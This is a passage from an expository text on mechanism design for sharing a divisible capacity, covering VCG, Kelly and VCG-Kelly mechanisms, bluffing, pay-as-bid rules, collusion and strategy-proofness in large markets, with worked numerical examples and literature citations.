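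Economists call these Groves payments, after Theodore Groves. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no other payments make an efficient rule strategy-proof if users can have any utilities. In 1979, Bengt Holmström extended the result to narrower families of utilities, such as the concave ones, in which a smooth path within the family connects any two members.

An operator who charges λ per unit uses the price list T(x) = x·P(x). Its slope is P(x) + x·P′(x), or λ + μᵢx, which is too steep by μᵢx, the amount that the user shades. In the two-user running example, P(x) = x, so charging the single price gives the list x², while charging the area under P gives x²/2. A user with marginal utility 10 − x buys 3.33 units under the first list and the efficient 5 units under the second. Charging λ is compatible with truthful reporting only where the residual supply line is flat,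 which makes the user a price taker.

### The VCG mechanism step by step

If a user who gets nothing must also pay nothing, the constant in the Groves payment is zero. This leaves the VCG mechanism, which works as follows:

1. Each user reports a whole utility curve.
2. The operator divides the capacity to maximize total reported utility.
3. For each user, the operator calculates how much reported utility the others would have had if that user had stayed away.
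4. The user pays the difference between that figure and the reported utility the others actually get.

In the two-user example, a lone user would take all 10 units and get a utility of 50. With both present, each gets 5 units and a utility of 37.5. Each therefore pays the difference, 12.5, compared with 25 at the clearing price. This payment also equals the area under the residual supply line, since the rival values the first unit it gives up at almost nothing and the fifth at almost 5.

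Johari and Tsitsiklis explain why truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others report. A user's payoff is their true utility plus the others' reported utility, minus a number the user cannot influence. The operator maximizes total reported utility, so when a user reports truthfully, the operator's choice also maximizes that user's payoff.

Suppose one user in the example shades as before and takes only 3.33 units. The clearing price drops from 5 to 3.33, and the user's payment drops from 12.5 to 5.6. But their payoff also drops, from 25 to 22.2, because the lower price does not reduce what they pay for the units they keep. Their loss of 2.8 equals the fall in total utility.

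### Different prices and lower revenue

The four-user example from the previous section shows how VCG prices differ. One user has marginal utility 14 − x, three have 10 − x, and all four share 20 units.

| | Amount | Payment at the truthful price of 6 | VCG payment | VCG payment per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large user | 8 | 48 | 37.3 | 4.67 |
| Each small user | 4 | 24 | 21.3 | 5.33 |

The large user pays less per unit than the small users do. Without the large user, each small user would have 6.67 units and value another at only 3.33, so the large user's first units cost little. A small user's first unit costs 4.67, because the large user would still want more capacity if that small user were absent.

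VCG raises 101 here, less than the 120 that truthful users would pay at a single price. But users facing a single price would misreport, and at equilibrium the single price raises about 89 in the Kelly game and 70 when users submit whole curves. VCG raises more than either and also divides the capacity efficiently.

The truthful price limits the revenue an efficient mechanism can guarantee. Yang and Hajek (2006), in *Revenue and Stability of a Mechanism for Efficient Allocation*, consider mechanisms that have an efficient equilibrium for every set of well-behaved concave utilities and let users opt out for free. They prove that at least one efficient equilibrium charges no user noticeably more than λ per unit. An operator who knew the utilities in advance could charge more. In the two-user example, they could offer each user 5 units for almost 37.5, the full value, but the same offer would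 divide the capacity badly among other users.

### When nobody should keep the money

Sometimes the users share a resource among themselves, and any money they pay to an outsider is a loss to the group. *Almost Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Scalar Bids* (Thirumulanathan, Vinay and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of people sharing a communication channel and an organization dividing its funds among departments. Another theorem of Green and Laffont shows that, if the possible utilities are varied enough, no strategy-proof and efficient rule can make the payments always sum to zero.

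With two users, a VCG operator cannot return any of the money if users are free to stay out and no outsider adds funds. User 1's rebate can depend only on user 2's report, since otherwise it would affect what user 1 wants to report. If user 1 has no use for the capacity, neither user pays anything, so there is no money to return and user 1's rebate must be zero. Because the rebate does not depend on user 1's report, it must be zero whatever user 1 reports.

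With more users, the mechanism can return some of the money as rebates. Thirumulanathan and colleagues study a version in which each user submits a single number as a bid. They set each user's rebate as a weighted sum of the other users' bids, ranked by size, and choose the weights to keep the worst-case surplus small. In their simulations, the rebates reduced the surplus significantly.

Leonid Hurwicz had found a similar conflict in 1972. Chremos and Malikopoulos (2022), in *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering*, credit him with introducing incentive compatibility, the requirement that rules give people a reason to report truthfully. He showed that when two people who each own some of two goods trade with each other, no strategy-proof rule always leaves both at least as well off as before and also reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which neither can gain without the other losing.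 The result assumes that they can have any of the usual preferences, in which people want more of each good and like mixtures. VCG avoids this conflict only because an outsider keeps the payments. If money is one of the two goods, taking some of it away from the traders is inefficient.

Later work shows that the problem persists when, as in this model, money adds to utility one for one. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2014), in *Strategy-proofness and Pareto-efficiency in quasi-linear exchange economies*, identify a family of such utilities for which every strategy-proof and Pareto-efficient rule for two people is dictatorial. With more people, the result also requires a mild form of continuity and that no one can change another person's outcome by changing their report unless their own outcome changes too.

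Giving up strategy-proofness in rare cases does not solve the problem either. Tierney studies trade in one divisible good and money, where each person can refuse a trade they dislike. For a large class of utilities, an efficient rule is "densely manipulable", meaning that arbitrarily close to any set of utilities there is another for which someone gains by misreporting.

### VCG payments with one number

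VCG requires users to report whole utility curves, which Kelly's mechanism was meant to avoid. *VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods* (Yang and Hajek, 2007) combines the two. Each user i reports a number wᵢ, and the operator applies the VCG rules as if that user's utility from an allocation x were wᵢ log x. Johari and Tsitsiklis independently developed a more general version.

The capacity is still divided in proportion to the bids. If the others' bids add up to S, the price along user i's residual supply curve is S/(C − x), as in the Kelly game. The area under this curve up to user i's amount is

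S ln(C/(C − xᵢ)) = S ln(1 + wᵢ/S).

In Kelly's mechanism, the user would pay wᵢ, which is xᵢ times the price at the end of the same curve. The VCG payment is smaller because the earlier units cost less than the last one.

The last unit costs S/(C − xᵢ), which equals the total of all bids divided by C and is therefore the same for everyone. Each user buys until the next unit is worth that price to them. These are the KKT conditions for the best division, so any Nash equilibrium in which everyone bids is efficient. In the two-user example, both bid 25, as price takers would in Kelly's mechanism, and each gets 5 units and pays 25 ln 2, or 17.3. A user who cut their bid to 14.7, the best reply to 25 in the Kelly game, would lower their payoff from 20.2 to 18.6.

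Truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy. A user's bid is a single number, so it can match the slope of their true utility at only one amount of capacity, and the amount they receive depends on the other bids. In the example, the best reply to a rival's bid of S is 10√S − S, which is 25 if the rival bids 25, 23.2 if the rival bids 40, and 21.6 if the rival bids 10. One number per user is therefore enough for efficient Nash equilibria, but making truthful reporting a dominant strategy generally requires users to report their whole utility curves.

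Thirumulanathan and colleagues note an exception when everyone's true utility is known to belong to the family of stand-in curves, because one number then describes it completely. With logarithmic utilities aᵢ log x, for example, bidding aᵢ is a dominant strategy, whereas the same users would bid less than aᵢ in the Kelly game.

### ESPA and the choice of payments

Rajiv Maheswaran and Tamer Başar had already found a family of one-number mechanisms with efficient equilibria. Maheswaran and Basar (2006), in *Efficient signal proportional allocation (ESPA) mechanisms*, also divide the capacity in proportion to the bids. The operator chooses an increasing function g and charges g(B) for the next unit when the bids total B. As a user's bid grows from zero to wᵢ, the total rises and each further bit of capacity costs more. The payment adds up these costs:

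C·S ∫₀^wᵢ g(t + S)/(t + S)² dt.

With g(B) = B/C, the payment is again S ln(1 + wᵢ/S). With g(B) = B²/C, it is wᵢS, the user's own bid times the sum of the others' bids. The function g affects the payments but not the division of capacity at the efficient equilibrium, where g(B) = λ.

Yang and Hajek found these mechanisms independently. They also proved that, with proportional shares and under some regularity conditions, any payment rule that always gives a unique, efficient equilibrium must belong to a slightly larger family, in which g may depend on the individual bids as well as their total.

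The operator has the same freedom in VCG-Kelly, where the logarithm is only one possible choice of fixed function. The stand-in curves can also have slope wᵢ/x^α, like the scaled curves that Caragiannis and colleagues use with a single price. In the two-user example, every α gives the efficient division but a different payment:

| α | Payment by each user | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 22.7 | 45.5 |
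| 1 (logarithm) | 17.3 | 34.7 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 5.5 |

When α is small, the rival's stand-in curve is almost flat, so every unit costs nearly 5. When α is large, the curve is steep, and the first few units are almost free. Yang and Hajek proved that the revenue can be anything between zero and λC, depending on α. An operator who only wants to cover a cost in that range can therefore choose an α that covers it exactly. In Yang and Hajek's simpler ESPA-type mechanisms, larger users always pay less per unit.

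### Bluffing

The one-number mechanisms also have bad equilibria. Suppose the payment rule is S ln(1 + wᵢ/S), and one user in the two-user example bids 100 while the other bids zero. The second user stays out because their first unit would cost 10, which is all it is worth to them, and further units would cost more. The first user gets all 10 units and pays nothing, since there are no other bids. Neither can gain by changing their bid, but total utility is 50 instead of 75.

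Yang and Hajek call this a bluff, because the user claims a value much higher than their true value and scares the other users away. A bluff can destroy almost all of the utility. If capacity is worth 0.01 per unit to the bluffer and 1 per unit to the rival, total utility is 1 percent of the maximum.

Johari and Tsitsiklis point out that the full VCG mechanism has such equilibria too. Under full VCG, however, the rival who stays out could report truthfully and never do worse, whatever the bluffer does, while a user who can send only one number has no strategy with that guarantee.

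There are several ways to rule out bluffs:

- If at least two users value their first bit of capacity without limit, nobody can frighten them away. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that every equilibrium is then efficient. Logarithmic utilities meet this condition, but the utilities in the running example do not.
- The operator can add a tiny bid of their own, as in Maheswaran and Başar's fix for the lone bidder in Kelly's mechanism. As this bid shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches an efficient one.
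- Users can start from positive bids and adjust them gradually. Each raises their bid if another unit is worth more than it costs and lowers it if not, changing it at a rate proportional to its size. For smooth, strictly concave utilities, Yang and Hajek prove that the bids converge to an efficient equilibrium even when bluffing equilibria exist.

To follow this adjustment process, users need to know only their own utility, bid and amount of capacity. But the proof requires all users to adjust continuously and at the same proportional rate, which Yang and Hajek acknowledge is a limitation in real networks.

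### One bid for a whole route

On networks, the three-quarters guarantee for Kelly's mechanism requires users to bid separately on every link. Yang and Hajek's 2007 paper shows how this guarantee can fail if each user makes one bid for a whole route. Suppose a network has 81 links, each with one unit of capacity and a local user who values that capacity at 1 per unit. One long-distance user needs all the links together and values the route at 9 per unit. The best division gives all the capacity to the local users, for a total utility of 81.

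At equilibrium, the long-distance user gets 0.9 units on every link, and total utility is 16.2, or 20 percent of the maximum. If a local user bids more, the long-distance user gets less on all 81 links, so the other 80 local users benefit without paying. Each local user therefore bids very little. With more links and a suitably higher value for the long-distance user, the efficiency ratio can get arbitrarily close to zero. Another example, with two links, has no equilibrium.

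VCG-Kelly avoids both problems and still collects only one number from each user. The proof that every equilibrium is efficient requires each link to have at least two users who need only that link and whose marginal utility is infinite at zero capacity.

### Users who pay what they bid

The operator can also keep Kelly's rule that everyone pays their bid, but change how the capacity is divided. Sanghavi and Hajek, in *Optimal Allocation of a Divisible Good to Strategic Buyers*, found the best rule of this kind for two users. If the lower bid is w and the higher bid is h, the low bidder gets the fraction w/(2h) of the capacity and the high bidder gets the rest.

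The low bidder pays 2h/C per unit, which depends only on the rival's bid, so they take the price as given and have no reason to shade their bid. The high bidder still has some influence on their own price but gets a volume discount. In the running example, both users bid 25 and each gets 5 units at the truthful price of 5 per unit, compared with 2.5 in the Kelly game.

With linear utilities, the low bidder buys until the unit price equals their value, so their payoff is zero. The equilibrium bids turn out to be in the same ratio as the users' values. If capacity is worth 1 per unit to the high-value user and a to the other, the low-value user gets the fraction a/2, and total utility is

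1 − a/2 + a²/2.

Total utility is smallest at a = 1/2, where it equals 7/8. The price of anarchy is therefore 8/7, compared with about 1.21 for two users in the Kelly game. With a = 0.6, total utility is 0.88, compared with 0.85 under Kelly's rule.

No other pay-your-bid rule can guarantee more than 7/8 if it treats users alike, does not depend on the currency of the bids, and makes each user's amount a concave function of their own bid. Under these conditions, equal bids give equal shares, and a bid of zero gives nothing. A concave function cannot lie below the straight line between these two points, so a user who bids w against a higher bid h gets at least w/(2h). Any larger share for a low-value user would reduce total utility.

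Sanghavi and Hajek extended the rule to more users. The guarantee is about 87.4 percent for three users and 87.35 percent for four, and their calculations suggest that it does not fall further with more users. However, Caragiannis and Voudouris show that when users have payment caps, the rule guarantees only a third of the best possible liquid welfare, while Kelly's mechanism guarantees half.

### Keeping a single price

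An efficient equilibrium at a single price of λ is possible if the operator asks for slightly more information. In one mechanism that Yang and Hajek describe, each user names a number that determines their share, and two of the users also propose a price. Everyone pays the higher of the two proposed prices. If both propose λ, neither can lower the price alone. At any lower price, users would want more than the capacity and would keep raising their numbers to get it. This is still only a Nash equilibrium, since the best share to ask for depends on what the others do.

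If truthful reporting has to be a dominant strategy, the operator can post a price before seeing any reports. Users can't influence the price, so they ask for the amount they want. But the operator has to guess the price. If users with marginal utilities 15 − x and 10 − x share 10 units, a price of 7.5 gives the best division. At a price of 8, they want 7 and 2 units, and one unit is left over. At a price of 4, they want 11 and 6, which is more than the capacity.

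The operator then has to ration, and some ways of rationing bring back the incentive to misreport. For example, if users get amounts in proportion to their requests, they can get more by asking for more. A better rule gives each user the smaller of their request and a common cap. At a price of 4, the cap is 5 units, and neither user can raise it by asking for more. Total utility is 100, compared with 106.25 for the best division. Erlanson and Szwagrzak (2014), in *Strategy-proof package assignment*, prove that a broad class of such rules is strategy-proof, including rules for several resources at once.

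Strategy-proofness does not prevent users from misreporting together. Under VCG, each user's payment depends on what the others report. In the two-user example, both users can claim a marginal utility of 10 for their first 5 units and zero after that. Each gets 5 units and pays nothing, since the other claims no use for more. Neither can gain by breaking the agreement, because a sixth unit would cost 10 and is worth less than 5.

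Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, studies which mechanisms are group-strategy-proof, meaning no group can misreport together so that some members gain and none lose. He considers a buyer who purchases whole units from several sellers, but the results have counterparts for an operator who sells to users. He proves that a group-strategy-proof mechanism cannot guarantee an efficient division of a fixed number of units.

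He also describes every such mechanism that treats users alike, charges a single price and lets users buy as much as they want at that price. In the selling version, the operator announces a price for each possible number of buyers, with a lower price when there are more buyers. The operator first offers the lowest price to everyone. Users who do not want even one unit at that price leave, and the price rises to the one announced for the number who remain. This repeats until nobody else leaves.

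For example, suppose the price is 3 with three buyers, 4 with two and 6 with one, and three users value their first units at 9, 5 and 2.5. The third user leaves at a price of 3, so the other two buy at 4. They would prefer to pay 3, but that would require the third user to pay 3 for a unit worth 2.5.

If the users could exchange money, the other two could compensate the third. Hagen shows that if users can trade money and units among themselves, the only collusion-proof mechanism is a fixed price per unit, possibly with lump-sum payments that don't depend on the reports. A single posted price also does at least as well for the operator, on average, as several prices if the users' utilities are independent draws from the same distribution and each unit is worth the same to the operator.

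## What changes as the market grows

As a market grows, each user has less influence on the price and less to gain from shading. The price approaches the level it would have under truthful reporting, at a rate that depends on whether one user shades or all of them do.

### One shading user and many

In the running example, the best cut for a user who faces n − 1 truthful rivals is 5/(n + 1) units, by the earlier formulas. This cut lowers the price by 5/(n² − 1) and raises the user's payoff by 25/(2(n² − 1)). With ten times as many users, the price drop and the payoff gain are both about a hundred times smaller.

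If every user shades, the price rises toward the truthful price more slowly as the market grows. The gap is 5/n in the Kelly game and 5/(n − 2) when users submit whole curves.

| Users | One user shades | Everyone shades, Kelly game | Everyone shades, whole curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.949 | 4.5 | 4.375 |
| 100 | 4.9995 | 4.95 | 4.949 |
| 1,000 | 4.999995 | 4.995 | 4.995 |

The two speeds differ because a user who shades optimally lowers their reported curve by about 5/n, and only 1/n of that shift passes into the price. When all n users do this, the price falls by the full 5/n.

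In the Kelly game, revenue is 25(n − 1) instead of 25n, so the operator loses 25, the truthful payment of one user, however many users there are. As n grows, this loss becomes a smaller fraction of revenue.

Each user has little reason to keep shading. With 100 users submitting whole curves, each is 0.255 better off than if everyone were truthful. But a user who switched to truthful reporting while the others kept shading would lose only 0.0013. If the effort of working out how to shade outweighs that loss, truthful reporting is the better choice, and if all users reason this way, the price returns to 5.

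### How the loss of utility shrinks

Identical users lose no total utility, so we need a market where users differ. Take the earlier example in which one large user has marginal utility 14 − x, three small users have 10 − x, and they share 20 units. Now copy the whole market, with ten or a hundred times as many users of each kind and as much capacity. When users submit whole curves, the equilibrium is:

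| Users | Price (truthful: 6) | Each large user's amount (truthful: 8) | Total utility lost | Maximum total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 7 | 0.67 | 176 |
| 40 | 5.87 | 7.92 | 0.039 | 1,760 |
| 400 | 5.99 | 7.99 | 0.0038 | 17,600 |

With 40 users, the price is still 2 percent too low, but the users lose only about 0.002 percent of the maximum total utility. The loss per user is roughly the amount of capacity that each large user fails to get, multiplied by the difference between what that capacity is worth to the large user and to the small users who hold it. Both factors shrink in proportion to 1/n.

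Economists have found similar rates in markets where sellers also bid. Rustichini's *Convergence to Price-Taking Behavior in a Simple Market* considers m buyers and m sellers who know only their own values and trade at one clearing price. In every symmetric equilibrium, traders misreport by an amount of order 1/m, and the corresponding influence is of order 1/m². Satterthwaite and Williams's *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism* (2002) compares mechanisms by how fast their worst-case inefficiency disappears as the market grows, and shows that no plausible mechanism reduces it faster than trade at a single clearing price.

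### When the gain from misreporting vanishes

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, asked when a user's gain from misreporting goes to zero as the number of users rises. They studied consumers who trade goods with each other, and found two sufficient conditions:

- The market grows by replication, as in the table above.
- The market approaches a limit at which the equilibrium prices vary continuously, so that a small change in the economy changes them only a little.

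An example from Azevedo and Budish's *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2017) shows that, without continuity, one user can still lower the price in a large market. Every user wants 2 units, values each at 100 and has no use for a third, and there are 2 units per user. Demand equals supply at any price from 0 to 100, and the operator picks the highest of these prices. If one user asks for only 1 unit, nobody wants the leftover unit at any positive price, so the price drops to zero. That user's payoff rises from 0 to 100, even with a million users.

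More rivals normally reduce a user's price impact, but here each rival's marginal utility curve drops vertically from 100 to 0 at 2 units, and no number of rivals can offset an infinitely steep drop.

Suppose instead that the value of extra capacity falls from 100 to 0 over the next hundredth of a unit. The price is still 100 if everyone is truthful, and a user's best misreport is still to ask for 1 unit. The rivals now absorb the leftover unit if there are enough of them:

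| Users | Price after one user gives up a unit | That user's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,001 | 90 | 10 |
| 10,001 | 99 | 1 |

The gain from misreporting vanishes as the market grows, but a market of 101 users is still too small for that. The number needed depends on how steep users' curves are near the clearing price.

Users can also create the steepness themselves. In the earlier equilibrium where ten users share 50 units for free, everyone reports a curve that falls by 9 per unit near 5 units. The same strategy works for any number of users n if the curves fall by n − 1 per unit at that point, so even a million users could hold the price at zero. Price impact stays at 1 because the reported curves get steeper as fast as the market grows. These equilibria depend on users knowing the supply in advance.

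### Which clearing price the operator picks

When several prices clear the market, whether replication removes the incentive to misreport can depend on which price the operator chooses. Tajika and Kazumura (2016), in *Non-manipulability of Walrasian mechanisms in economies with a large number of objects*, give an example with whole units. There are 2 units for sale. One user values each of 2 units at 1, and another values each of 2 units at 2. In any replica, the high-value users get everything, and every price from 1 to 2 clears the market.

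If the operator charges the highest clearing price, a high-value user can report a value of 1.5 instead of 2 and still get 2 units, while the price falls from 2 to 1.5. This works however many copies of the market there are. If the operator charges the lowest clearing price, the price is 1, and misreporting doesn't lower it because any unit that a high-value user gives up goes to a low-value user at the same price.

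Tajika and Kazumura prove that this holds generally for whole units when each further unit is worth no more than the one before. Under the lowest-price rule, no user can gain by misreporting once the number of copies exceeds the largest amount that any user gets. This is because some type of user is just willing to buy one more unit at the clearing price, and enough copies of that type can absorb everything that one user might give up. The residual supply is therefore flat over the range that matters. In the running example, where capacity is perfectly divisible, the residual supply is never quite flat, so the gain from misreporting shrinks as copies are added but never reaches zero.

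### Strategy-proofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish define a test for mechanisms based on the idea that incentives improve with market size. They assume finitely many possible types and scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1. In an auction, a type is a value per unit and a limit on the number of units. Let m be a probability distribution over the types, and let uₜ(r; m, n) be the expected utility of a user of type t who reports r when the other n − 1 reports are drawn independently from m.

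A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for every m that gives each type a positive probability and every ε > 0, there is a market size n₀ such that

uₜ(t; m, n) ≥ uₜ(r; m, n) − ε

for all n ≥ n₀ and all types t and r. Truthful reporting is then within ε of the best report.

This relaxes strategy-proofness in two ways. Truthful reporting only has to be approximately best, and only in a large enough market. It also only has to be best on average over the others' possible reports, which Azevedo and Budish call the interim view, not against each particular set of reports. This is because users in a large market may have a sense of what the others want, perhaps a wrong one, but do not know their actual reports.

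Uniform pricing passes because of the second relaxation. In the example where everyone else certainly wants 2 units at 100, a user can always drive the price to zero, so uniform pricing is not even approximately strategy-proof against every set of reports. Uncertainty about the rivals' values is not enough to prevent this. If each rival wants 2 units at either 100 or 200, asking for 1 unit still very probably drives the price to zero. Requiring every type to have a positive probability rules out such beliefs, which Azevedo and Budish consider unrealistically precise.

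The requirement is still much stronger than an approximate Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Truthful reporting must be nearly best for every distribution in which all types are possible, not only for the one that everybody believes in, as that equilibrium requires. Users with mistaken beliefs can therefore also safely tell the truth.

### Why uniform pricing passes and pay-as-bid fails

Under a uniform price, as the number of users n grows, the clearing price usually settles where average demand equals the supply per user. No user can then affect the price noticeably, and at a given price a user does best by getting the amount they truly want. In the borderline case where average demand exactly equals supply at some price, the clearing price keeps jumping between two levels, each with probability one half, but the chance that any one user determines which one occurs goes to zero.

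In a pay-as-bid auction, the winners pay their own bids. If the lowest winning bid settles at 5, a user who values units at 10 wins the same amount by bidding 6 as by bidding 10, but pays 4 less per unit. This saving does not shrink as more users join. A user with a good guess about the price can therefore benefit from misreporting without having any influence on it.

The general proof uses envy-freeness, the condition that no user prefers another's amount and payment to their own. If a user pretends to be another type, the change in their payoff has two parts.

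1. The user gets what the other type gets. If the mechanism is envy-free, this can't be a gain.
2. The user changes the overall mix of reports. From the interim view, this effect vanishes as n grows.

Uniform pricing is envy-free because every user could have bought anyone else's amount at the same price. Under pay-as-bid pricing, a user who pays 10 per unit envies one who pays 6.

Azevedo and Budish also prove that the gain from misreporting in an envy-free mechanism shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, or faster. In the running example it shrinks much faster, as 1/n², but in some markets it shrinks only as fast as 1/√n. One such market has 2 units per user, and each rival wants 4 units, which it values at 100 or 25 per unit with equal probability. A user who values 4 units at 100 per unit can report 26 instead.

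With 100 rivals and 202 units, reporting 26 instead of the truth changes the user's payoff only if exactly 50 rivals have the high value. A truthful report would then set the price at 100 and give the user a payoff of zero. Reporting 26 lowers the price to 26, and the user gets the 2 units that the high-value rivals leave, for a payoff of 148. The probability of an exact 50–50 split is about 8 percent, so misreporting adds an average of 11.8 to the expected payoff of 138 from telling the truth. With 10,000 rivals, the probability is 0.8 percent and the gain is 1.2, so the gain falls only tenfold when the market grows a hundredfold.

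### What the test leaves open

The definition guarantees that a large enough n₀ exists, but n₀ depends on ε and on the distribution of types. An operator with 50 users can't tell from the classification alone whether 50 is enough, and needs an estimate of each user's price impact.

The definition also keeps any user's demand from growing along with the market, because the list of types is finite and does not change as n grows. *Envy-Freeness and Implementation in Large Economies* (Jackson and Kremer, 2003) summarizes related work on exchange economies. With a finite list of types, reporting truthfully to a market-clearing mechanism becomes a dominant strategy in a large economy, but without one the mechanism runs into problems unless users' beliefs about each other are also restricted.

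The definition also does not directly cover Kelly's mechanism, because in it users name payments instead of reporting their types, and even a price taker's best payment depends on the price.

Studies of government bond auctions fit the classification well. Azevedo and Budish cite estimates of considerable shading in pay-as-bid auctions, but negligible shading under uniform prices with as few as 13 bidders. In the running example, though, 13 users who submit whole curves would lower the price by 9 percent. Flatter curves could plausibly explain the difference. If marginal utility were 5.05 − 0.01x, so that users valued extra units almost equally, the same 13 users would lower the price by less than 0.1 percent.

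The Wharton business school adopted a mechanism that passes the test for its course allocation, in which students buy places with an artificial currency. In its training manual, the school advised students to report their true preferences because one student among 1,600 can't influence the clearing prices.

### Exact strategy-proofness in a large market

If users were infinitely many and each infinitely small, charging a clearing price would be both efficient and exactly strategy-proof. When people trade goods they own, however, it is hard to design mechanisms that are exactly strategy-proof at every finite size and approach efficiency as the market grows. Córdoba and Hammond (1998) explain why in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson had shown that strategy-proof rules stay inefficient even in the limit if they meet some natural conditions,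 including letting people refuse to trade, ignoring names, and not letting anyone change another person's outcome without changing their own.

Córdoba and Hammond relax the last two conditions and accept a small chance that someone can gain by misreporting. They divide the traders into two groups and set each group's prices using only the other group's reports, so traders cannot influence their own prices. Since the two groups' trades will not quite balance, one additional trader absorbs the difference, and small fees make it likely that this trader does not lose. As the economy grows, the outcome approaches the market-clearing one for everyone except the balancing trader, and the probability that anyone can manipulate the mechanism goes to zero.

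An operator who divides a capacity could similarly split the users into two halves and charge each half the price at which the other half, according to its reports, would demand half of the capacity. Demand at those prices would rarely match supply exactly, so the operator would need spare capacity or would have to leave some idle.

### A crowd with one large user

One user can have a lot of influence no matter how many users a market has. In the worst case for Kelly's mechanism, the number of small users grows without limit, but the high-value user keeps half of the capacity and the price stays at half its price-taking level.

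Almost all users in that market are effectively price takers. In the Kelly game, a user discounts marginal utility by their share of the capacity. Shares add up to 1, so at most nine users can have more than 10 percent each. At least 991 of 1,000 users therefore discount by 10 percent or less. The main result of *Convergence of strategic behavior to price taking* (2009) generalizes this to markets with many goods. Whatever the users' characteristics, the proportion whose behavior differs substantially from price taking goes to zero as the number of users grows.

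In *Price Taking as the Asymptotic Limit of Strategic Behavior*, Koutsougeras gives conditions under which every trader, not just most of them, ends up close to price taking. The traders' preferences and initial holdings must come from a bounded set that stays the same as the market grows, and the average amount of each good offered for sale must not shrink to zero. The first condition excludes a trader whose holdings grow with the market.

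For the Kelly game, the largest user's share alone gives a guarantee. The proof of the three-quarters bound shows that if the high-value user has a share d, total utility is at least d + (1 − d)² of the maximum. In the straight-line games that the proof uses, value per unit rises with a user's share, so the high-value user is also the largest one. If the largest share is s, the efficiency ratio is therefore at least

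s + (1 − s)² = 1 − s(1 − s).

This bound falls as s rises to one half, so if no one's share exceeds s, where s ≤ 1/2, the bound for s applies. The price is also at least 1 − s times its price-taking level, as shown in the earlier section on the Kelly game.

| Largest share | Price, compared with price taking | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | at least 50% | at least 0.75 |
| 25% | at least 75% | at least 0.81 |
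| 10% | at least 90% | at least 0.91 |
| 5% | at least 95% | at least 0.95 |
| 1% | at least 99% | at least 0.99 |

We can't improve the efficiency bound using the largest share alone. If one user values the capacity at 1 and a crowd of tiny users values it at just over 0.9, the high-value user gets about a tenth of it and total utility is about 0.91. The same argument gives a better guarantee when the price is less responsive. For ψ = 1/4 and a largest share of 10 percent, the efficiency ratio is at least 0.976.

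The number of users does not appear in these bounds, so ten equal users have the same guarantee as ten thousand users whose largest share is 10 percent. The price bound is specific to the Kelly game. If users instead submit whole curves for a known supply, they can hold the price at zero however small their shares are.

### More capacity for the same users

A market can also grow because there is more to sell. Tajika and Kazumura point to a US spectrum auction with nearly 1,600 licenses and only 70 bidders. In their model, where goods are sold in whole units, adding capacity doesn't always remove the incentive to misreport.

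Suppose one user values the first unit at 20 and every further unit at 10, while a second user values the first unit at 25 and every further unit at 5. If the capacity is at least two units, the second user gets one unit, the first user gets the rest, and the lowest clearing price is 10. If the first user claims to value further units at only 8, they get the same amount at a price of 8. They save 2 on every unit they buy, so their total saving grows with the capacity.

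Tajika and Kazumura say that one user asymptotically dominates another if, at every amount beyond some threshold, the next unit is worth more to the first user than to the second. Their condition of no asymptotic domination requires that no user dominates all the others. If this condition holds and there are enough units, no user can gain by misreporting.

If values are whole numbers, each user's value for another unit eventually stops falling and stays constant. When at least two users share the highest of these constant values, the price settles at that value once there are enough units. If one of these users then asks for less, another takes the units at the same price.

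The condition is hard to meet because the two values have to be exactly equal. If the second user in the example valued further units at 9 instead of 5, the first could still cut the price from 10 to just above 9 on every unit. The condition holds if every user has a limit on how much they can use, but then a large enough capacity makes the price zero anyway.

### Coalitions

Several small users who shade together can have as much influence as one large user. Suppose a coalition of m of the n users in the running example choose their reports to maximize their joint payoff, and the others report truthfully. If each member cuts their amount by one unit, the price falls by m/(n − m). The best cut is 5m/(n + m) units per member, which lowers the price by 5m²/(n² − m²). This price drop depends only on the coalition's share of users, m/n, so ten users out of 100 lower the price as much as one user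 out of ten.

| Coalition's share of the users | Price | Gain per member | Gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.95 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 4.67 | 0.83 | 1.72 |
| 50% | 3.33 | 4.17 | 9.72 |

As with a single shading user, the outsiders gain about twice as much as the members, which makes the coalition hard to hold together. In a coalition of ten among 100 users, each member gains 0.13. If one member leaves and reports truthfully while the other nine adjust, the price rises slightly, but the defector still gains 0.20. Members would need a way to detect and punish defection. A company that bids through several accounts does not have this problem, so an operator who judges competition by counting accounts may overestimate it.

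Real markets are often concentrated enough for these effects to matter. The 1998 figure for US Treasury auctions given earlier implies that the top five bidders had an average share of just under 10 percent each, so a coordinated group of all five would have nearly half of the issue. Ausubel and colleagues report that electricity and spectrum markets are even more concentrated.

The number of bidders can depend on the payment rule. Milton Friedman argued that pay-as-bid auctions discourage less sophisticated bidders, who risk overpaying, and that this shelters dealers from competition and makes it easier for them to collude. Azevedo and Budish cite evidence that more bidders took part after the US Treasury switched to uniform prices.
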